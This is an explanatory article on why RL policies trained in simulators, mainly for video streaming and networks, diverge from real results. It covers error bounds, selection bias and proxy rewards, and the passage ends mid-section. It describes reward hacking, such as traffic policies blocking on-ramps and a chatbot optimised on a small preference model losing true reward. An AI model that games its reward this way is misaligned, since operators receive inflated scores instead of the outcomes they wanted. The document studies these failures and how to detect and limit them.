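# Simulated rewards that omit user behaviour and outside interference: how learned policies diverge from real results, and how the gap is monitored

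## What a simulated reward measures and what it leaves out

Video players, mobile networks and server clusters depend on controllers, programs that read a few measurements and repeatedly decide what the system should do next. Engineers used to write the decision rules by hand, but many now use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns the rule by trial and error. Most of the trials happen in a simulator, a program that computes how the system would have responded to each choice. The rule, learned or handwritten, is called the policy, and the score that training tries to increase is called the reward. Simulators typically leave out how users react and what everyone else on the network is doing, so a policy can earn a high simulated reward and still perform worse than expected in real use.

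Streamed video is a good first case because the simulator is small. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate means more data per second of video and usually a better picture. The player downloads chunks one at a time into a buffer while it plays the ones already there, and a chunk cannot start playing until all of it has arrived. If the buffer runs empty, the video stalls, meaning the picture freezes until the next chunk arrives. The adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm picks the bitrate of each chunk. Each choice can affect later ones, because a large chunk on a slow connection drains the buffer and may force the next few chunks down to low quality.

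Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a neural network to make this choice. Pensieve's inputs are the throughput (data received per second) and download times of the last eight chunks, the buffer level, the available sizes of the next chunk, the previous bitrate and the number of chunks left. Its output is one of six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. For each chunk, the simulator reads the throughput from a trace, a recording of a real connection's speed over time, and calculates the download time from that and the chunk's bitrate alone. It subtracts the download time from the buffer, counts any shortfall as a stall, and adds the new chunk's playing time.

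The reward is a "quality of experience" score for the whole video:

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Here Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts a bitrate into a quality value, Tₙ is the stalling time that the chunk caused, and the last term penalises jumps in quality. In the simplest version, q(R) is the bitrate in megabits per second (Mbps) and the stalling penalty μ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels out the quality value of one chunk at the top bitrate.

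Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds of video, the last chunk came at 2.85 Mbps, and the trace gives a throughput of 1.9 Mbps. Another four-second chunk at 2.85 Mbps contains 11.4 megabits and takes 6 seconds to arrive. The player stalls for one second, which carries a penalty of 4.3, so the chunk earns 2.85 − 4.3 = −1.45. A chunk at 1.2 Mbps would arrive in about 2.5 seconds without a stall. It would lose 1.65 for the drop in quality and earn 1.2 − 1.65 = −0.45. The lower bitrate therefore earns a higher reward, and it also leaves more video in the buffer. The calculation includes nothing else, such as a viewer giving up and closing the window, or another device on the connection speeding up or slowing down because of what the player did.

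In 2017, Mao and colleagues reported average gains of 12% to 25% for Pensieve over the best existing algorithm, across replayed traces and some real connections. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) then tested Pensieve with the public in a randomised trial, described in *Learning in situ*, and it did not outperform a simple buffer-based rule. Researchers still use it as a standard example, most recently in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026).

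### Simulators, emulators and the real thing

Several kinds of test fall between a simulator and a running service. An emulator runs the real software over controlled network conditions. Mao and colleagues tested Pensieve this way, using an ordinary Chrome browser to fetch video from a real server through Mahimahi, a tool that varied the link's speed to follow a trace. A testbed adds real hardware in a laboratory but still has no ordinary users. A digital twin is a simulator tied to one system and updated from that system's measurements. *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) lists continuous correction from real data among the design principles of a digital twin.

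The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's score in the simulator and the same score measured in the real system. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π), where π is the policy and ψ is any measure of performance. The real outcome is broader and includes everything the policy achieves in use, such as what users experience, whether or not a formula captures it.

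Despite this gap, engineers train policies in simulation mainly because it is faster. Pensieve's simulator processes 100 hours of video downloads in 10 minutes, and Li and colleagues note that RL typically needs millions of interactions. They also stress that learning by trial means trying actions with unknown results, which is acceptable in a simulator that engineers can reset but much less acceptable on a phone network that people rely on. Engineers can also simulate rare emergencies whenever they need to.

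Yan and colleagues explain that a program can learn to predict download times from logs of past service, but a program that learns to make decisions needs an environment that responds to a series of them. Logs can't fully substitute for that environment because they record only what followed the choices somebody actually made, not what would have followed other choices.

### Three ways for the score to mislead

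The reward formula may be a poor stand-in for what people want. The simplest version of Pensieve's score uses bitrate as the measure of picture quality. Yan and colleagues found that the relation between the two varies from chunk to chunk, and that algorithms which maximise bitrate do not necessarily improve the picture to match. The formula's weights are equally debatable. Because viewers differ, Mao and colleagues tried three versions. Ignoring the penalty for jumps in quality, raising one chunk from 1,200 to 1,850 kilobits per second is worth about 0.15 seconds of stalling in the simplest version, and more than a second in the version meant for people who insist on high definition. Only evidence from viewers could show which version better reflects what they want.

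A bad reward formula doesn't always produce a sim-to-real gap in the strict sense. If the score is total bitrate minus stalls, and the simulator predicts both perfectly, then the gap G(π) is zero even if viewers dislike the result. Detecting this kind of fault requires measuring a different quantity, because comparing simulated scores with measured ones will never reveal it.

A simulated system can also respond wrongly to the policy's actions. Pensieve's simulator takes throughput from the trace regardless of what the player does, but Mao and colleagues found a case where throughput depended on the policy. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, starts a transfer slowly and then speeds up. It may return to the slow start after an idle spell, and a player goes idle when its buffer is full. On an emulated 6 Mbps link, players that requested small, low-bitrate chunks got noticeably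 less than 6 Mbps. Disabling this restart at the server gave every bitrate the full speed. This changes the real system to match the simulator, which is a sensible fix for anyone who owns the server.

Recordings of neighbours' traffic can't be reliably replayed under new network conditions, because most senders on the Internet run congestion control and slow down when they detect signs of an overloaded network. *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet* (Floyd and Paxson, 2001) calls such recordings "shaped", because the timing of the packets reflects the conditions on the network at the time. The same connection would have behaved differently elsewhere, so replaying it in a new setting gives "plausible but inaccurate results", often with no outward sign that anything is wrong.

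Suppose a video player got 3 Mbps when a trace was recorded because someone in the house was downloading a large file, which took the rest of the bandwidth. If the player had requested larger chunks and kept the connection busier, the download might well have slowed down and left it 4 Mbps, but a simulator replaying the trace would still give it 3 Mbps.

Floyd and Paxson offered a partial remedy: record what each application had to send, and let the simulated network determine when the packets go. They noted that this is difficult for some Internet video, because congestion changes what the application sends as well as when. ABR streaming behaves this way. Lower network layers also matter, even without competing traffic. In *Cross-Layer Effects on Training Neural Algorithms for Video Streaming*, Gil Pereira, Schmidt and Herfet (2018) showed that the performance of policies trained in Pensieve's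 manner depends on the simulator's implementation and the underlying congestion-control algorithm.

A simulator that responds correctly to every action can still mislead if its input conditions differ from those in real use. Mao and colleagues kept only traces with an average throughput below 6 Mbps and a minimum above 0.2 Mbps. They excluded very fast connections because the top bitrate is always right on them, and very slow ones because no bitrate works for long stretches. That seems a fair way to compare algorithms, but it removes some of the connections on which viewers suffer most. In the trial that Yan and colleagues ran, connections averaging under 6 Mbps made up 14% of viewing time and 83% of stalls, so a small share of the inputs can account for most of the stalls. Floyd and Paxson had made the more general point that on a network the size of the Internet, rare events happen routinely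 somewhere.

A simulation's inputs can also go out of date. Floyd and Paxson reported that the median file transfer at one laboratory was 4,500 bytes in October 1992 and 2,100 bytes five months later, with each median based on tens of thousands of transfers.

Li and colleagues trained a policy to manage a mobile network's shared pool of baseband units, the processors that handle radio signals for the antennas, using user traffic patterns from historical data. When they added random noise to those patterns, the reward dropped. Their "real" network was the same simulator with the noise added, so the experiment isolates the effect of shifted inputs quite cleanly. However, the size of the drop depends on how much noise they added, so it is not an estimate for a live network.

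Da and colleagues instead sort the causes of the gap by the parts of the mathematical model behind RL: what the controller observes, which actions it can take, how the system moves from one state to the next, and the reward. They put delayed actions and noisy measurements under their own headings, though both amount to a simulated system that behaves wrongly around the policy. Separating wrong responses from unrepresentative inputs is useful in practice because better recordings can fix the inputs but not a simulated network that never reacts.

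### Where users and outside interference fit

Omitted factors differ in whether they respond to the policy's actions. A microwave oven disturbs the household Wi-Fi regardless of what the video player is doing, so recordings can capture this external interference if they cover enough homes. A rival download is also external interference, but it slows down when the player takes more bandwidth, so a fixed recording of it will be wrong whenever the new policy behaves differently from the old one. The reward can also omit interference that the player causes, such as damage to a neighbour's video call, if it counts only the player's own stream.

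User behaviour likewise belongs in three places: the reward formula, the inputs and the system's response. The formula should reflect what viewers value, and the inputs should include when and where they watch, such as on a train or at nine in the evening, when their neighbours are also online. Viewers' reactions are part of the system's response and are probably the hardest to get right. Floyd and Paxson observed that people logged in to a remote computer over a congested network may end their sessions early, or stick to commands that produce little output. Similarly, a viewer who leaves after the second stall makes the session shorter than the one the policy was optimised for. A simulator that plays every video to the end keeps adding rewards for chunks that this viewer would not have watched.

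### Exploiting an error and merely transferring badly

Reward hacking means raising the computed reward without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. A flaw in the reward formula alone can cause this, as when a policy uses more data for higher bitrates that make no visible difference. An error in the simulator can also cause it, and it is then easy to confuse with an ordinary failure to transfer from simulation to real use.

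In the slow-start example, suppose an engineer deploys a Pensieve-style policy on a server where the restart behaviour is still on. In the simulator, a player that fills its buffer, sits idle and then requests another chunk gets the full speed of the link at once. On the real server it does not, so the simulator overrates that pattern of requests. Training tries many variations and reinforces whatever scores best, so if the overrated pattern brings any advantage, training will tend to drift towards it, even without any intention on the policy's part.

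A policy trained on network recordings from Norwegian buses and trains, one of Pensieve's data sources, may also do badly on a satellite link. If so, it does badly because its training included no satellite links, not because training steered it towards the places where the simulator is wrong about them.

In both cases the measured score falls short of the simulated one, so a single comparison cannot tell them apart, but repeating it after further training can. Exploitation gets worse with optimisation because each round of training selects again for whatever the simulator overrates. Past some point, the real outcome may fall while the simulated reward keeps rising. The satellite gap isn't caused by optimisation, so more training on Norwegian buses should leave it roughly unchanged. An engineer who can make only a few real measurements would therefore learn more by testing the policy at several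 stages of training than by testing the final version several times.

The distinction blurs when there are few traces. A policy trained for long enough on a small set of recordings can learn quirks specific to them, and the resulting gap between simulated and real results also grows with training. This seems to count as exploitation, since the policy gains simulated reward from an error, in this case the small sample. Pensieve's mobile data carry some of this risk. Mao and colleagues cut 1,000 traces of 320 seconds each, about 89 hours in all, from what they describe as 30 minutes of measurements, so the traces must overlap heavily.

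### What the simulator is for

How much a simulator's omissions matter depends on whether the policy trained in it is deployed. Nan Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, separates two uses that researchers often conflate. In the first, engineers deploy the policy they trained in the simulator, so the simulator has to closely replicate the real system. Jiang calls this kind of simulator a "digital twin", though the term usually also implies a live feed from one particular system. In the second, engineers use what Jiang calls a "vibe simulator" only to check that the data collection, the learning algorithm and the final evaluation work together. They then discard the policy and train a new one on data from the real system.

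The distinction between a replica and a sandbox came out of a misunderstanding. Jiang suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, meaning a sandbox that would take little effort to build. His collaborator thought he meant a replica, and objected that modelling how radio beams reflect would be an enormous research project in itself.

A rehearsal simulator must reproduce the constraints of the real project. It can tolerate errors in its physics, and a high reward in it does not predict real results. If the engineers will have only logged data from the live system, they must use only logged data in the simulator. Jiang claims only that a successful rehearsal rules out methods that never had a chance. He also doubts that replicas are always feasible, especially where human psychology is involved, though he mentions language models that imitate users as one recent attempt.

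Pensieve falls between the two. Its simulator is about as crude as a sandbox, yet Mao and colleagues deployed the policy trained in it. They argued that no simulation captures everything, but that a policy can still perform very well if its training covers a large enough variety of network conditions. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of unrepresentative inputs. It is much less clear that variety helps with wrong responses from the simulator, because throughput in the simulator never depends on the player, whatever trace it uses.

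Paxson and Floyd described a similar difficulty with network simulations in *Why We Don't Know How To Simulate The Internet* (1997), and returned to the argument in a later paper. They still thought simulations were good for understanding how a network behaves and for revealing surprises, and Floyd relied on them for years. But they distrusted bare numbers, such as a claim that one protocol performs 23% better than another, because a small change to the model or to a detail of the simulator's code might change the result. They accepted such claims for a narrow question about a well-defined environment, once someone had verified the simulator.

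They added that agreement between a simulation and a mathematical analysis proves little when both rest on the same model. The same caution applies to the emulated part of Pensieve's evaluation. Its test traces were a random fifth of the collection that also supplied the training traces, and although the emulator ran real TCP, the link's capacity still followed a recording that the player's actions could not change.

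## Theory: why optimisation enlarges a simulator's errors

Small errors at each step of a simulation can compound into a large error in a policy's estimated performance over a whole run, because each step starts from the result of the last. Training adds to the problem because it reinforces behaviour that scores well through simulator error as readily as behaviour that is actually good. Mathematical results describe both effects precisely and help identify which omissions are harmless.

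### How small errors add up over a run

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It compares the value of one policy in two systems, here the simulator and the real one. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by gᵗ, where the discount g is slightly below 1. If each step earns between 0 and R, the value cannot exceed R + gR + g²R + … = R/(1 − g).

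Suppose the simulator's reward is off by at most e_R at each step, and its probabilities for the next state are off by at most e_P in total variation. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move between outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. Writing V for the real value and V̂ for the simulated one, the lemma is:

|V̂ − V| ≤ e_R/(1 − g) + g·e_P·R/(1 − g)²

The proof looks one step ahead. Let D be the largest gap between V̂ and V over all starting states. At any state, the current reward contributes at most e_R to the gap. The simulator may also put probability on the wrong next states, up to a share e_P, and a wrong state changes the remaining total by at most R/(1 − g), so this adds at most g·e_P·R/(1 − g). Even after a correct step, the simulator can misjudge the rest of the run by up to D, which adds g·D. Therefore

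D ≤ e_R + g·e_P·R/(1 − g) + g·D

and solving for D gives the lemma.

With R = 1, g = 0.99, perfect rewards (e_R = 0) and a transition error of 1% (e_P = 0.01), the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99, and the largest possible value is 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about the total reward, even though the simulator is 99% right at each step.

Part of this comes from slack in the proof. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) note that the usual proof lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. They instead tracked how much the two distributions still overlap after each step, and obtained a bound that no proof can improve, which is 49.75 in this example.

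Their worst case is simple and fits video streaming fairly well. Each chunk earns a reward of 1 for as long as the viewer keeps watching, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per chunk. In the simulator the viewer never leaves, so the value is 100. In reality the viewer has a 1% chance of leaving for good after each chunk, which lowers the value to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. Leaving out this rare user reaction therefore nearly doubles the simulated value.

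A worst-case bound like this covers every policy, including those not yet trained. It also shows which errors to worry about, since the reward-error term grows in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1 − g), roughly the number of steps that matter, while the transition-error term grows with its square. But the bound only limits how large the gap can be, so a bound of 99 is compatible with a gap of zero. Because it applies equally to a trained policy and to one picked at random, it cannot by itself show that training widens the gap.

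Versions of the lemma that average the error account for the effect of training. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest transition error with the average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for simulators learned from data, with one term for the simulator's error on the data and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Training changes which states the policy visits, so a simulator that was accurate for the old policy may be inaccurate in the states the new policy visits.

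### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

Lobel and Parr show that the policy ranked first by the simulator falls short of the best available policy by at most twice the error bound. In the worst case, the simulator underestimates the value of the best policy and overestimates the value of the one it ranks first, each by the full bound.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks*, derived a bound of this kind for policies trained in a digital twin. They define a distance between each state of the real network and its counterpart in the twin, made up of the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the states that follow. If d is the largest such distance and s is how far the policy falls short of the best one inside the twin, then

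real shortfall ≤ 2d/(1 − g) + s·(1 + g)/(1 − g)

This distance is useful because it leaves out mistakes that don't affect rewards. If the twin moves the network to the wrong state but that state leads to the same rewards, d stays small, whereas total variation counts the mistake in full.

The guarantee is weak in practice, though. Because d is hard to compute, Tao and colleagues also give a version based on total variation that is easier to compute. With the numbers used above (g = 0.99, a 1% transition error and rewards up to 1), that version allows a shortfall of 19,800, although no policy can lose more than 100. Doubling the bound from the original simulation lemma gives 198, which is a hundred times smaller but also uninformative because it still exceeds 100.

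The distance is also hard to measure. The paper's theorem gives a number of samples that is sufficient for a chosen accuracy, though fewer might be enough. For a tiny network with 100 states, g = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, suppose we want to estimate the distance that is easier to compute to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The sufficient number is then about 150 million samples of every action in every state of the twin, and as many again from the real network. The twin was supposed to make it unnecessary to try every action in every state of the real network.

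Tao and colleagues' experiments support the shape of the bound more than its size. They trained policies to decide which service requests a 5G network should admit, using digital twins with wrong estimates of profits, arrival rates or service times. Over hundreds of runs, the worst shortfall rose almost linearly with the twin's error. However, the "real" network was also a simulation, with the same structure and the correct parameters, so the experiments don't show what happens when a twin omits a factor altogether.

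In *OpenTwin*, which describes a digital twin for mobile networks, Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) add that the bound does not use the differences an operator observes while the network is running. They also warn that a twin can reproduce every measurement so far and still provide no evidence of how often it will be wrong about a particular action.

### Selection by error

Suppose an engineer scores several policies in a simulator and deploys the one with the highest score. To isolate the effect of choosing, assume that all the policies are equally good in reality, and that the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The winner is then the policy with the most favourable error, so its score is too high on average, even though the simulator is unbiased.

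The expected maximum of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54. For 100 draws it is 2.51, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 5%, the winning score is too high by an average of about 7.7%, 12.5% and 16.2%, respectively. Comparing more candidates therefore raises the reported score without improving real performance.

Policies usually do differ in quality, so selecting the one with the highest score brings some real gain. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of 100 scores is on average 17.7% above the mean, and half of that is error. The chosen policy is therefore well above average but delivers only half the predicted gain.

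Errors are seldom independent, because all the policies run in the same simulator. The shared part of the error shifts every score equally, so it cannot affect which policy wins. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overstatement due to selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 equally good candidates, it falls from 12.5% with independent errors to 8.9% at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.0% at 0.9.

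Correlation between the candidates' errors makes the choice of policy more reliable, but it does much less to make the winner's score accurate. A simulator without competing traffic probably overrates nearly every policy, and this shared error stays in the score even if the engineer compares only a few candidates.

Reinforcement learning differs from picking among 1,000 fixed candidates in two ways that have opposite effects on the size of the error. Successive policies resemble each other, so their errors are highly correlated and the effective number of candidates is much smaller than the number of training steps. Training also drifts towards favourable errors, as in the slow-start example, instead of drawing policies at random, and these errors need not follow a normal distribution.

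Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, build their theory on this difference. The usual way to fit a simulator to data minimises its average prediction error. A simulator could predict 99% of transitions correctly, they note, and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to repeat. They propose choosing the simulator M̂ that minimises the largest error over all policies π:

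min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where M is the real system. In effect, one player adjusts the simulator while an opponent searches for the policy that it misjudges most. Dann and colleagues prove that the opponent's search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward for each step is an estimate of the simulator's error at that step. An engineer could therefore use ordinary training tools to find out where a simulator is easiest to exploit.

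In experiments on simulated control tasks, this approach cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best real performance. However, the method needs data from wherever the opponent goes. This data is easy to collect when the "real" system is another program, but on a live phone network it would mean collecting data on behaviour that an engineer already suspects performs badly.

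### A queue without spare capacity

Optimisation can enlarge an error even when there is no luck involved and only one number to choose. Consider a server that receives 80 requests a second. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals and random processing times, the mean delay in seconds is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both quantities in requests per second. Capacity costs money, and the target is a mean delay of 50 milliseconds. The cheapest solution leaves a margin of 20 requests a second, so the optimiser chooses a capacity of 100.

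Two factors that the simulator omits increase this delay. Other jobs on the same machine take 15% of the capacity, which reduces it from 100 to 85 requests a second and raises the mean delay to 1/5 of a second, or 200 ms. Impatient users then resend some requests, which adds 5% to the arrivals and brings them to 84 a second. The margin is now one request a second, and the mean delay is one second.

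| Capacity chosen | Simulated delay | With interference | With interference and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 ms | 200 ms | 1,000 ms |
| 120 | 25 ms | 45 ms | 56 ms |
| 200 | 8.3 ms | 11.1 ms | 11.6 ms |

The omitted factors are the same in every row, but they multiply the delay by 20 at a capacity of 100 and by only about 1.4 at a capacity of 200. They increase the delay most at the cheapest choice because the optimiser removes any margin that has no use in the simulator. The margin is needed to handle interference and retries, which the simulator omits.

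The example also shows how validation at one capacity can miss a large error at another. Suppose the service had always run at a capacity of 200. An engineer comparing the simulator with measurements would find a difference of about 3 ms and might reasonably call the simulator accurate. An optimiser using the same simulator would then cut capacity to 100, where the simulator is wrong by 950 ms.

Assuming fixed retries is also generous, because users probably retry more as the delay grows. If the extra arrivals reach 6.25% instead of 5%, they equal the remaining capacity and the queue grows without limit. Meeting the target with 5% retries takes a capacity of about 122.4. The simulator omits retries, so its recommendation saves roughly a fifth of the server's cost but misses the target by a factor of 20.

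### Omissions in the reward

A reward formula that leaves something out is what theorists call a proxy, a score that stands in for the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when a proxy is open to reward hacking. Let J₁ be a policy's true value and J₂ its value under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if some policies π and π′ exist with

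J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round. A tie doesn't count.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy omits the kitchen, it never reverses the ranking of two cleaning plans, although it produces some ties. If it also omits the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). For this robot, omitting rooms is safe as long as their total value is no more than that of any single room the proxy still counts.

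Even that safety disappears once policies can be random. In the example where the proxy omits only the kitchen, suppose the robot can clean each room with some probability. Cleaning the attic for certain has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with 90% probability has a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Whenever a proxy gives the same value to two policies whose true values differ, a small change in something it does count can make it rank them in the wrong order.

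Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. A proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the best proxy score does not remove this limit. For any finite list of policies, however, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

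This definition is deliberately strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem compares two rewards in one environment. The definition carries over easily to a simulator with wrong dynamics if J₂ is the simulated value, but the proof does not, because the same policy then visits different states in the simulator and the real system.

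### Staying close to a known policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that a reward designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a score that rises and falls with the true objective under that behaviour. They therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy, such as the one already in service, and require the proxy and true rewards to have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is arguably closer to what an operator cares about, which is whether the new policy is worse than the old one.

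Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is minus the total commuting time. The two correlate well under normal driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so normal driving had not shown whether the correlation would hold in that situation.

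The remedy is to penalise the new policy for going where the base policy seldom went. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance by comparing the share of time that each policy spends in each combination of state and action, called its occupancy measure. The χ² divergence is the average of (new share / old share − 1), taken over what the new policy does. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

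where each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy.

Suppose the base policy spends 10% of its time in some situation, and the new policy spends 50% there and divides the rest of its time among other situations in the same proportions as before. Then χ² is about 1.78. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy gain must exceed 0.58 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement, and with a correlation of 0.5, it must exceed 1.15. A weaker correlation therefore justifies a smaller departure from the base policy.

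Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in three settings from earlier proxy-reward experiments by Pan and colleagues: a simulated pandemic where the proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, simulated insulin dosing where it rewards cheap treatment, and traffic. They added a chatbot trained on a small model of human preferences, and used a larger model to represent the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

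| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| χ² penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

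Training without a penalty made every result much worse than the base policy. Penalising only unusual actions prevented the collapse but did not improve the pandemic or insulin results, because small differences in each action can accumulate. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each dose looks almost identical to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. A network controller that admits slightly too much traffic at every step could fill a queue in the same way.

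These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best in each case. Finding that strength requires access to the true reward, which an operator normally lacks, but this may not be a serious obstacle because occupancy penalties worked reasonably well over a range of strengths. A more basic limitation appears in the pandemic column, where the penalised policy gained about 1 point over the base policy when almost 10 were available, so most of the possible improvement lay in behaviour that the penalty discouraged. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from this framework.

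The guarantee covers a wrong reward in a correct environment, but not a simulator that responds wrongly. A similar idea for that case is called pessimism. Dann and colleagues describe methods that penalise a policy for actions outside the known data, and others that train several simulators and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The second approach will miss errors caused by leaving out users if every simulator omits them, because the shared omission produces no disagreement.

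In the queue example, pessimism is a safety margin. An engineer who plans for losing 15% of capacity but overlooks retries would choose 118 instead of 100. The real delay would be about 61 ms, which misses the target slightly, whereas the optimiser's choice misses it by almost a second. Planning for lost capacity also gives a good deal of protection against retries, because both use up the same margin.

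### What a cautious policy never discovers

Pessimism also has a drawback, because a simulator can underrate a policy as well as overrate it. The policy avoids any action the simulator underrates, so it never generates the data that would correct the error. It does use overrated actions, and their disappointing results can correct the simulator.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) analyses this case. Its simulator uses historical data to average over a hidden variable, such as customer demand. As long as real outcomes still follow the simulator's averages, no strategy beats the simulator's best policy, so leaving the variable out does no harm. Problems arise when the variable's distribution changes. A shop that keeps placing its old orders and selling out doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too.

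They construct a system with two actions, in which the unused action improves a little every time the policy takes the other. The unused action eventually becomes the better one and its advantage keeps growing, so the accumulated loss grows with the square of time. Recalibrating the simulator more often does not help, because the data from the action in use never change.

Detecting such a change sometimes means taking an action that looks worse, and Parikh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting loss. If trying the action loses at least p when nothing has changed, then any test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the change has an expected loss of at least 0.85p. In their simulation of a fleet of vending machines, extra data improved results by no more than a few percent when stocking mistakes cost little. When mistakes cost a lot and demand had shifted at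 many machines, deliberate experiments gave the best results in most scenarios.

They assume that actions taken at one shop do not affect another, and they acknowledge that this fails when two shops share customers. The same problem arises whenever video players share a link, because a test on some of them may change the results of the rest.

### When an omission is harmless

Omitting something from a simulator does not harm the choice between policies if their ranking stays the same. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator without the static predicts the scene badly, but it assigns every policy the right value because nothing that earns reward depends on the static. The ranking can also stay the same when the values are wrong. If a simulator omits an extra start-up delay that is the same for every video policy, all the scores are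 too high by the same amount and the best policy still ranks first.

Most decisions do not require a simulator to match reality exactly. If two policies differ by 6% in simulation and neither score is off by more than 2%, the better one is still ahead by at least 2% in reality. Errors common to both policies can be much larger, because they cancel in the comparison. So a simulator that is too inaccurate to predict the delay in milliseconds may still be good enough for choosing between two designs.

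The ranking has to reflect the whole objective, including any target. In the queue example, more capacity means less delay both in the simulator and in reality, so the omitted factors don't change how capacities rank by delay. But the task was to find the cheapest capacity that meets the 50 ms target, and because of the omitted factors, the simulator's best answer, 100, misses that target in reality.

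Whether an omission is harmless also depends on which policies are being compared. A simulator may rank five handwritten rules correctly because all five keep plenty of video in the buffer and rarely meet the conditions that the simulator models wrongly. Training a neural network in the same simulator widens the comparison to every policy the network can represent, including those that run the buffer almost empty because the simulator does not penalise this.

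## Controlled experiments in simulators and on testbeds

A theoretical bound shows how large the gap between simulated and real results could be, but reveals little about its usual size. To find out, researchers can compute the intended reward alongside the proxy inside a simulator, or train a policy in a simulator and then run it on real hardware in a laboratory.

### Proxy and intended reward side by side

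In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine proxy rewards and then scored them on the intended rewards. They used the Atari game Riverraid and the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused. Some proxies included the right goals but gave them the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a related quantity, or measured the right quantity in only part of the system, for example by tracking traffic speed only near one junction.

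To see what happens as policies become more capable, they enlarged the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies, larger networks also earned less of the intended reward. With four of those five, the intended reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size, and the policy's behaviour changed at the same point.

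The clearest case is the on-ramp task, in which average speed is a proxy for a short commute. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, going as fast as possible but slowing down when too close to the car in front. The policy sets the acceleration of the self-driving cars based only on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, and only the larger ones learned to block the ramp.

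If the reward is average speed, stopping on the ramp can score higher than merging, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that merging slows 20 cars on the motorway from 100 to 92 km/h, and that the merging car also travels at 92. The average speed is then 92 km/h. If the car stays on the ramp, the average is 20 × 100 / 21, or about 95 km/h, even though that car never arrives. Similarly, a radio scheduler rewarded for total throughput could increase its reward by never serving a phone with a weak signal.

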